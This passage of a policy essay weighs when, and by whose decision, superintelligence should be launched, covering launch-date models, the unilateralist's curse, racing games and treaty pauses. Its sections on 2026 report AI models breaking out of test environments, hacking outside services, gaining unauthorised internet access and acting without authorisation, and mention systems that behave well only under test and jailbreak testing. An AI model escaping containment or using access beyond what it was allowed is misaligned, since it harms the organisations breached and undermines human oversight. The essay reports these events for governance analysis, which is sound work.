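In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers the related question of when to continue rapid AI progress for the sake of growth and when to stop. Notes on one of his talks (Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance, 2023) describe a planner who chooses how many years to use AI, when each year raises both consumption and the chance of extinction. Suppose AI adds 10% a year to consumption, carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If every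 doubling of consumption makes people happier by the same amount, the planner should run AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a standard alternative assumption, that the benefit of extra wealth fades faster, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

So the answer depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming very rich. Jones also found that the planner would tolerate far more risk if AI reduced mortality, because another decade of good health is worth nearly as much as the one before, while more wealth adds little to the life of someone already rich.

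The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the astronomical figures. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper, the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century. It can expect to survive only about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add just one. Removing that risk is astronomically valuable only if a long period of low risk follows. Many supporters of waiting think a well-made superintelligence would bring about such a period. Anyone who thinks further dangers would follow even a well-made superintelligence has much less reason to wait decades for one.

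### What would people choose?

Most people are neither strict utilitarians nor indifferent to what happens after they die. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, an admirer of Bostrom's earlier work, objects strongly to the 2026 paper on these grounds. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and the answer would no doubt depend on who was asked and how ill they were. But his objection is a fair challenge to a calculation made on people's behalf.

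He also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He says that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom has answered a similar objection by saying that a patient still decides whether to have surgery, and that it is useful for someone to set out the odds for her first. That defends setting out the odds, but an individual could not opt out of advanced AI the way a patient can refuse surgery.

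When Bostrom posted the paper online, one reader also objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. This seems right as a criticism of the person-affecting view taken alone. The view gives no weight even to people who will certainly be born if humanity survives, although more than 100 million babies are born every year and would make up a large share of the population by the end of a long wait. Bostrom had already told another commenter that he does not endorse the view all things considered, and that it might be one component of a more plausible position.

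Another reader pointed out that superintelligence could produce outcomes worse than death, for example if a few people used it to rule everyone else for ever. To include this in the now-or-never calculation, let y be the chance of 1,400 years that are as bad as an ordinary life is good. Launching raises expected welfare only if x + 2y is below 97%, so each percentage point of that outcome counts as much as two of extinction. The limit is still high, but it would be much lower for someone who thought such a life could be a hundred times as bad as an ordinary life is good.

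### What the models leave out

In all these models, waiting helps only because it makes the launch less likely to end in catastrophe. Supporters of waiting also hope that humanity would become wiser, share power more fairly and use superintelligence better. That belongs in the sum as well. If each year of waiting makes a successful future more valuable by a proportion w, the rule for launching becomes

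r = (m − w)/(k + m − w).

With w at 1%, the individual's best wait grows from about 9 years to 13. For humanity as a whole, even 0.1% would justify waiting for as long as the improvement lasted. But w could also be negative. If governments became more corrupt or hostile during the wait, and the future lost 1% of its value each year, humanity's best wait would drop from 39 years to about 16. People who take the impersonal view therefore need to know whether humanity is getting wiser, rather than whether it is already wise enough, and small errors about the trend change the best wait by decades.

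The starting risk matters just as much. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration ended with a median estimate of 0.12%, and the concerned group with 20%. If we treat these as the risk of launching today, the sceptics should launch now even if they care only about humanity's survival. If the concerned group also care only about survival, and risk falls by 10% a year, they should wait about 30 years.

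Errors in these calculations can also go unnoticed. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends Jones's model and considers pauses that make AI safer. In August 2025 he reported an error that had kept his code from finding the best overall answer. The corrected version showed that pausing was worthwhile in some cases.

Finally, the models assume a single decision-maker who can choose any date. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, another extension, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if!". Bostrom accepts that nobody has such control, and lists ways a real pause could backfire. It might come too early and leave people less willing to pause when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push the work into military laboratories, and a halt might become permanent. He prefers that a leading company use its lead to take extra precautions, since this pause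 would end automatically when a competitor caught up. But he estimates the present lead at a few months at most, which is shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his model.

Whoever chooses the date will also face a background hazard of their own. By the same formula, a government that believed it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would accept a 9% risk of catastrophe when humanity as a whole should accept only 1%.

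## Who would judge readiness, and by what procedure?

Every calculation of the best launch date assumes that somebody gets to choose it. In practice, several companies and the governments behind them could each decide to go ahead, based on their own judgment of the danger. Even if all of them were careful and cared only about humanity, this would lead to too many launches.

### One mistaken judge is enough

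Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when any one of several agents can do something that affects everybody. Each agent estimates how good the result will be. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the agent with the highest estimate acts. For example, many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia and did not. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two, remarking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

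Suppose the world is not ready for advanced AI, and each of N developers has an independent chance p of wrongly judging that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging that they are ready, the chance that at least one launches prematurely is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. This calculation assumes that no developer is greedy or reckless. Real companies also want to win, which makes a premature launch even more likely.

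Bidders at auctions face the same problem. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders therefore offer less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues think developers could make a similar adjustment by asking what they should believe if they were the only ones in favour. In one version of their model, if there is only one agent, it should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four, where 1 is the typical size of an error in the estimate.

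Few chief executives are likely to use a formula to discount their own judgement, so a vote is probably more practical. The table shows how often five developers would make each kind of mistake under different voting rules, if everybody accepted the result. The third column assumes that half of each developer's errors have a shared cause. In that case, there is a 5% chance that something misleads all five at once, and separate mistakes bring each developer's total error rate to 10%.

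| Votes needed to go ahead | Wrongly going ahead, independent errors | Wrongly going ahead, half of errors shared | Wrongly refusing, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 28% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 5% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5% | 41% |

A majority rule cuts the 41% chance of a premature launch to about 1%. Unanimity almost eliminates premature launches, but if the world is ready, it leaves a 41% chance that somebody wrongly blocks the launch. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the Norse god Baldr, who could have left the underworld if everything in the world had wept for him, but stayed because one giantess refused. Requiring four votes out of five may be a reasonable compromise for people who think a premature launch is much worse than a delay.

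Shared errors weaken the curse, because five developers who all make the same mistake are no more dangerous than one. But they also limit how much a vote can reduce the risk, which under the assumptions in the third column would stay at 5% or higher however many judges were added. AI developers could easily share errors, since they read the same research and use similar tests, and a system that behaved well only during testing might fool all of them. Five approvals based on one test are worth little more than one approval, so having judges with different evidence matters more than having many judges.

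*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose, a principle of conformity that tells well-meaning agents to become less willing to act, or to block others, on their own judgement. The essay points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support the principle. Much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. But most of those people risked their own money or reputation, and others could recover if they were wrong. Rabbits were a disaster for Australian farmers, but the country survived to learn from it. No one person's mistake has ever ended the species, so history is a poor guide to how much independence to allow when a mistake could do that.

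### Would anyone obey a refusal?

A vote on whether humanity is ready to build advanced AI offers no protection if the losing side builds it anyway. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that this description may be too pessimistic.

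He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If yours rushes and gets there first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. When the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too, since you would lower the risk and perhaps win. But when the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, so a government that announces that its rival is bound to cheat may cause the race it fears.

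Roussel and colleagues work out when two states would be in this position. A safe win is again worth 1, catastrophe costs C, and racing carries a 15% risk of it. Pausing removes the risk but makes winning less likely, and in a winner-takes-all contest a safe loss is worth 0. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. They call this world Preemption.
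- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to. This is the world of Trust, and it matches Carlsmith's stag hunt.
- If C is above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. This is Safe Harmony.

If losing safely is worth, say, 0.3 instead of 0, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. So reassuring a rival that it will still do fairly well if it comes second makes a pause easier to keep.

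In the fourth world, Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind races. If the leader would win 80% of the time when both states followed the same policy, it would stick to a joint pause at almost any value of C, because racing adds little to its chances. The other state would stick to the pause only if C were above about 3.1. The state that is behind therefore has the stronger temptation to cheat, and inspectors should probably watch it most closely.

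The model's assumptions favour pausing. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, with no risk, whereas a real moratorium might last for decades and end with some danger remaining. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both sides agree on C, and they expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a pause. Carlsmith notes a related problem, which is that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever its rival does and would not want an agreement. A verdict of "not ready" would not sway such a government, so people who want a moratorium have to persuade it that the risk is real before they can bargain with it.

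### Brakes and green lights

Carlsmith wants governments and companies to build the ability to slow or stop development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He does not ask for a moratorium now. Building the ability to stop is easier to support than a halt, because people who disagree about today's risk can agree that they might need to stop later.

He thinks this is quite feasible within one country. A company would submit a case for the safety of its next system to a regulator, which would approve or reject it, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. Companies could keep competing, and the regulator would not control the AI. The company's trade secrets would be safe as long as the regulator's staff kept them confidential.

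The arrangement is harder to use between rival countries, because hardly anyone is neutral. To judge an American system properly, an international panel would need to see how it works. If some of its members were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, the United States would expect its most valuable secrets to leak, and China would have the same worry about its own. A panel with enough access to judge readiness may therefore help the projects it is meant to restrain. Carlsmith mentions possible solutions, such as verification by AI systems, but he is not confident that any would work.

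Restraint would also become less effective over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the leaders paused and this progress continued elsewhere, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a halt, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous systems for a few years, but not for decades.

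He therefore wants time limits to shape a halt's design from the start. Its rules should allow safety research on real AI systems, and officials should decide at each new level whether to continue, instead of waiting for someone to declare the problem solved. He worries most that this approach would concentrate power. If one international project or one dominant country both decided when to go ahead and controlled the resulting AI, nobody else could overrule it.

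Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that realistic pauses would make things worse, for three reasons. The first was that researchers learn to align AI by testing ideas on capable models and correcting what goes wrong. In her view, researchers had no such models before GPT-3 and produced mostly speculation that turned out to be useless or misleading, and a pause would bring back those conditions. The second was the sudden jump that Barnett also expects when a pause ends. If the price-performance of AI chips doubled every two and a half years, they would be 16 times better after a ten-year pause and 256 times better after twenty. The third was that research would move underground or to countries with weaker rules.

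The first argument is somewhat weaker now. Belrose was considering a pause at the level of GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. A pause today would leave researchers with far more capable models, some of which have misbehaved in ways worth studying. Her point about hardware is stronger, although governments could reduce the jump by raising the limits slowly. Belrose doubted they would be that careful. She expected the decision about when to lift the pause to become a political fight that had almost nothing to do with the state of safety research. The later history of gain-of-function research suggests she had a point.

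### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some work in 2026, which gives a little evidence about what makes them pause and who ends the pause. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says it immediately paused some runs in which its frontier models could execute code, and that its new security standards have caused great cost and delay.

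OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives another reason besides the attack. OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's own safety framework. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI presents its new measures as part of a broader tightening as models improve. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered what it called "more evidence of alignment".

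The second pause followed within weeks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says training resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards, and that OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The day before the announcement, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By early December the company was widening access to its Astra models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

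Anthropic's pause was similar. It disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post on its alignment and security work, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

So companies will stop for a while, at real cost, when their own systems cause an embarrassing accident. But in each case the company itself decided when it had done enough, and it judged whether it had fixed a security problem, not whether society was ready. Outside evaluators could report what was wrong at OpenAI, but the vulnerabilities they found came to light three weeks after training had resumed.

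Company leaders also called for restraint across the industry. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These are sensible measures, but an auditor can only advise if it has no power to stop a training run.

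In November OpenAI proposed that developers use perplexity to set common limits, an idea Altman linked to the accord. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a stronger model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the openness but points out that the measure covers only the first stage of training, and that companies are hard to compare because their data and their models' ways of splitting up text differ. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although nearly three years separate them. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of it.

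Some American politicians want to take the decision away from companies. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligence, create a new agency, and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. In November, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving machines. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Every company could sincerely favour a slower race and still wait for someone else to slow down first.

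### A five-year deadline

Finke suggests a procedure that would put the decision in other hands. He imagines that the members of NATO and China agree to cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI system, and that they raise the cap in steps when some relaxation condition holds. A good condition, he says, should do well on four criteria:

1. **Accuracy.** It should hold only when people have dealt with the risks, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper, or opponents of AI try to keep it from being met.
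2. **Verifiability.** All the parties should be able to see whether it holds.
3. **Preservation of sovereignty.** Governments should keep a plausible way out if they change their minds about the risks or benefits.
4. **Precedent.** Earlier treaties should have used something like it successfully.

Accuracy matters most to him, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He grades seven kinds of condition.

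| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the cap stays unless all parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
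| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to a later body | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. He rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table. Counting incidents seems to deserve less than a medium for accuracy, since he says that an absence of incidents under strict limits would tell us little about what happens without the limits. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

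Progress in preparedness is the only condition rated highly for accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to specify it. A treaty could rely on a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent being overruled. It could instead list technical problems for researchers to solve, or require an AI system to withstand attempts to make it misbehave. Finke describes a test of the last kind, in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours on one system and none got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

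He therefore recommends leaving the conditions to a new organisation, which would have five years to write them while the cap was in force. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

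This is the most complete answer so far to who decides and when, and the delay makes sense because five years of restrictions would show how safety research progresses under them. The plan's weakness is that the halt would end if governments could agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, whether or not anyone had solved the problems. The halt on whaling, by contrast, continued when nations could not agree. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 parties. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing an extension, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. Allies would not decide independently, so the real figure would be lower. Finke suggests, as an optional variation, that the agreement of a chosen subset of the parties could be enough. Given these numbers, that variation looks necessary.

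### Judges who can show their reasons

Members of such a body would also have to understand what they were approving. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers now write safety documents under great time pressure and with AI's help, so a document can look coherent even if no human understands the system it describes. A thorough safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise.

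Besides examining each decision-maker, they would require a separate document explaining why the shared understanding is good enough. It would have to show that the argument is coherent, that facts support it, that its simplifications are close enough to the truth for this decision, and that it fits what outside sources say, with any mismatch explained. Checking the simplifications is especially useful here because every argument about superintelligence relies on some, such as treating a country as a single rational player. A judge should be able to say which ones would change the answer if they were wrong.

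If each judge had to set out her reasons separately, shared errors would also be easier to spot. Five judges might approve a system, and their statements might show that all five relied on the same company's test. The chair could then send two of them to look for other evidence before the vote counted. This would take time, and nobody has tried it with real decision-makers. Barrett and colleagues add that people may be unable to understand a very advanced system at all. They think this would be useful to know, and a panel that reached this conclusion would have a good reason to refuse approval.

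### An assessment of late 2026

The table lists seven tests that a panel might have used to decide, at the end of 2026, whether the world was ready for superintelligence. They are disqualifying tests, so a failure is more informative than a pass. All of them come from proposals for waiting or for making better decisions.

| Test | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists broadly agree that developers can control superintelligence | Between 38% and 51% of surveyed AI researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster | Fail |
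| The public has accepted the project | In the main American poll, 64% had not | Fail |
| Developers can keep their systems inside test environments | OpenAI's models got out in July and September, and it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents | Fail |
| An outside body can stop a dangerous training run | Companies began and ended their own pauses, and the White House accord is voluntary | Fail in the United States |
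| Rival states can inspect each other's training | No agreement between the United States and China provides for it | Fail |
| Researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years | They are doing more safety work, but models still break out | Disputed |
| Decision-makers have shown that they understand what they would approve | Nobody has taken the tests that Barrett and colleagues devised | Unknown |

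Failing the third test is close to decisive evidence against readiness, because a society fit to hold superintelligence would almost certainly be able to keep today's weaker systems inside a test environment. Failing the first is weaker evidence, because a ready society might still contain many stubborn experts.

Assessors would probably argue most about that third test. An optimist could say that OpenAI found the problem, stopped, told the organisations affected and let outsiders probe its systems, which is how a responsible industry learns, and that companies that never look for break-outs would appear safer. A pessimist could answer that the same company had two serious failures in about two months, and that outsiders were still finding weaknesses after it resumed work. The two could settle part of this by agreeing now on which results would support each view. If break-outs become rare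 over the next year while METR and Redwood keep testing, the optimist has the better case.

Assessors would also disagree about whether an outside body could stop a developer. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a model off the European market, and the American government could presumably find legal grounds to halt a training run in an emergency. One assessor might accept these powers as sufficient. Another would want to see an official stop a run, because withdrawing a product from the market would not contain a system that escaped before it was sold.

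Both sides could quote OpenAI on alignment research. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's staff spent 77% more documented working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, and that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its AI agents could complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The first figure measures effort and the second measures ability, so comparing them can't show whether safety work or AI capability is ahead. Both figures are also OpenAI's own, though the company says the law should require developers to publish such measurements.

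Critics of waiting could accept every result in the table and still want to go ahead. People who favour waiting wrote most of the tests, and none of the tests measures whether another year would improve anything. If governments will be just as divided in 2030 and people will keep dying of curable diseases in the meantime, an unready world may gain little from delay. Supporters of waiting can answer that several of the failures look fixable within a few years. For example, companies can secure their test environments, and legislators can give a regulator the power to stop a training run. Anyone who wants to end the wait early should support doing both immediately.

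The panel would also have to agree on what it was judging. The same assessor could reasonably judge the world unready for superintelligence and still allow a company to release a slightly better chatbot. Many possible systems lie between those two, and developers move through them in steps of a few months. With only a verdict on superintelligence, a regulator would not know which of those steps to refuse.
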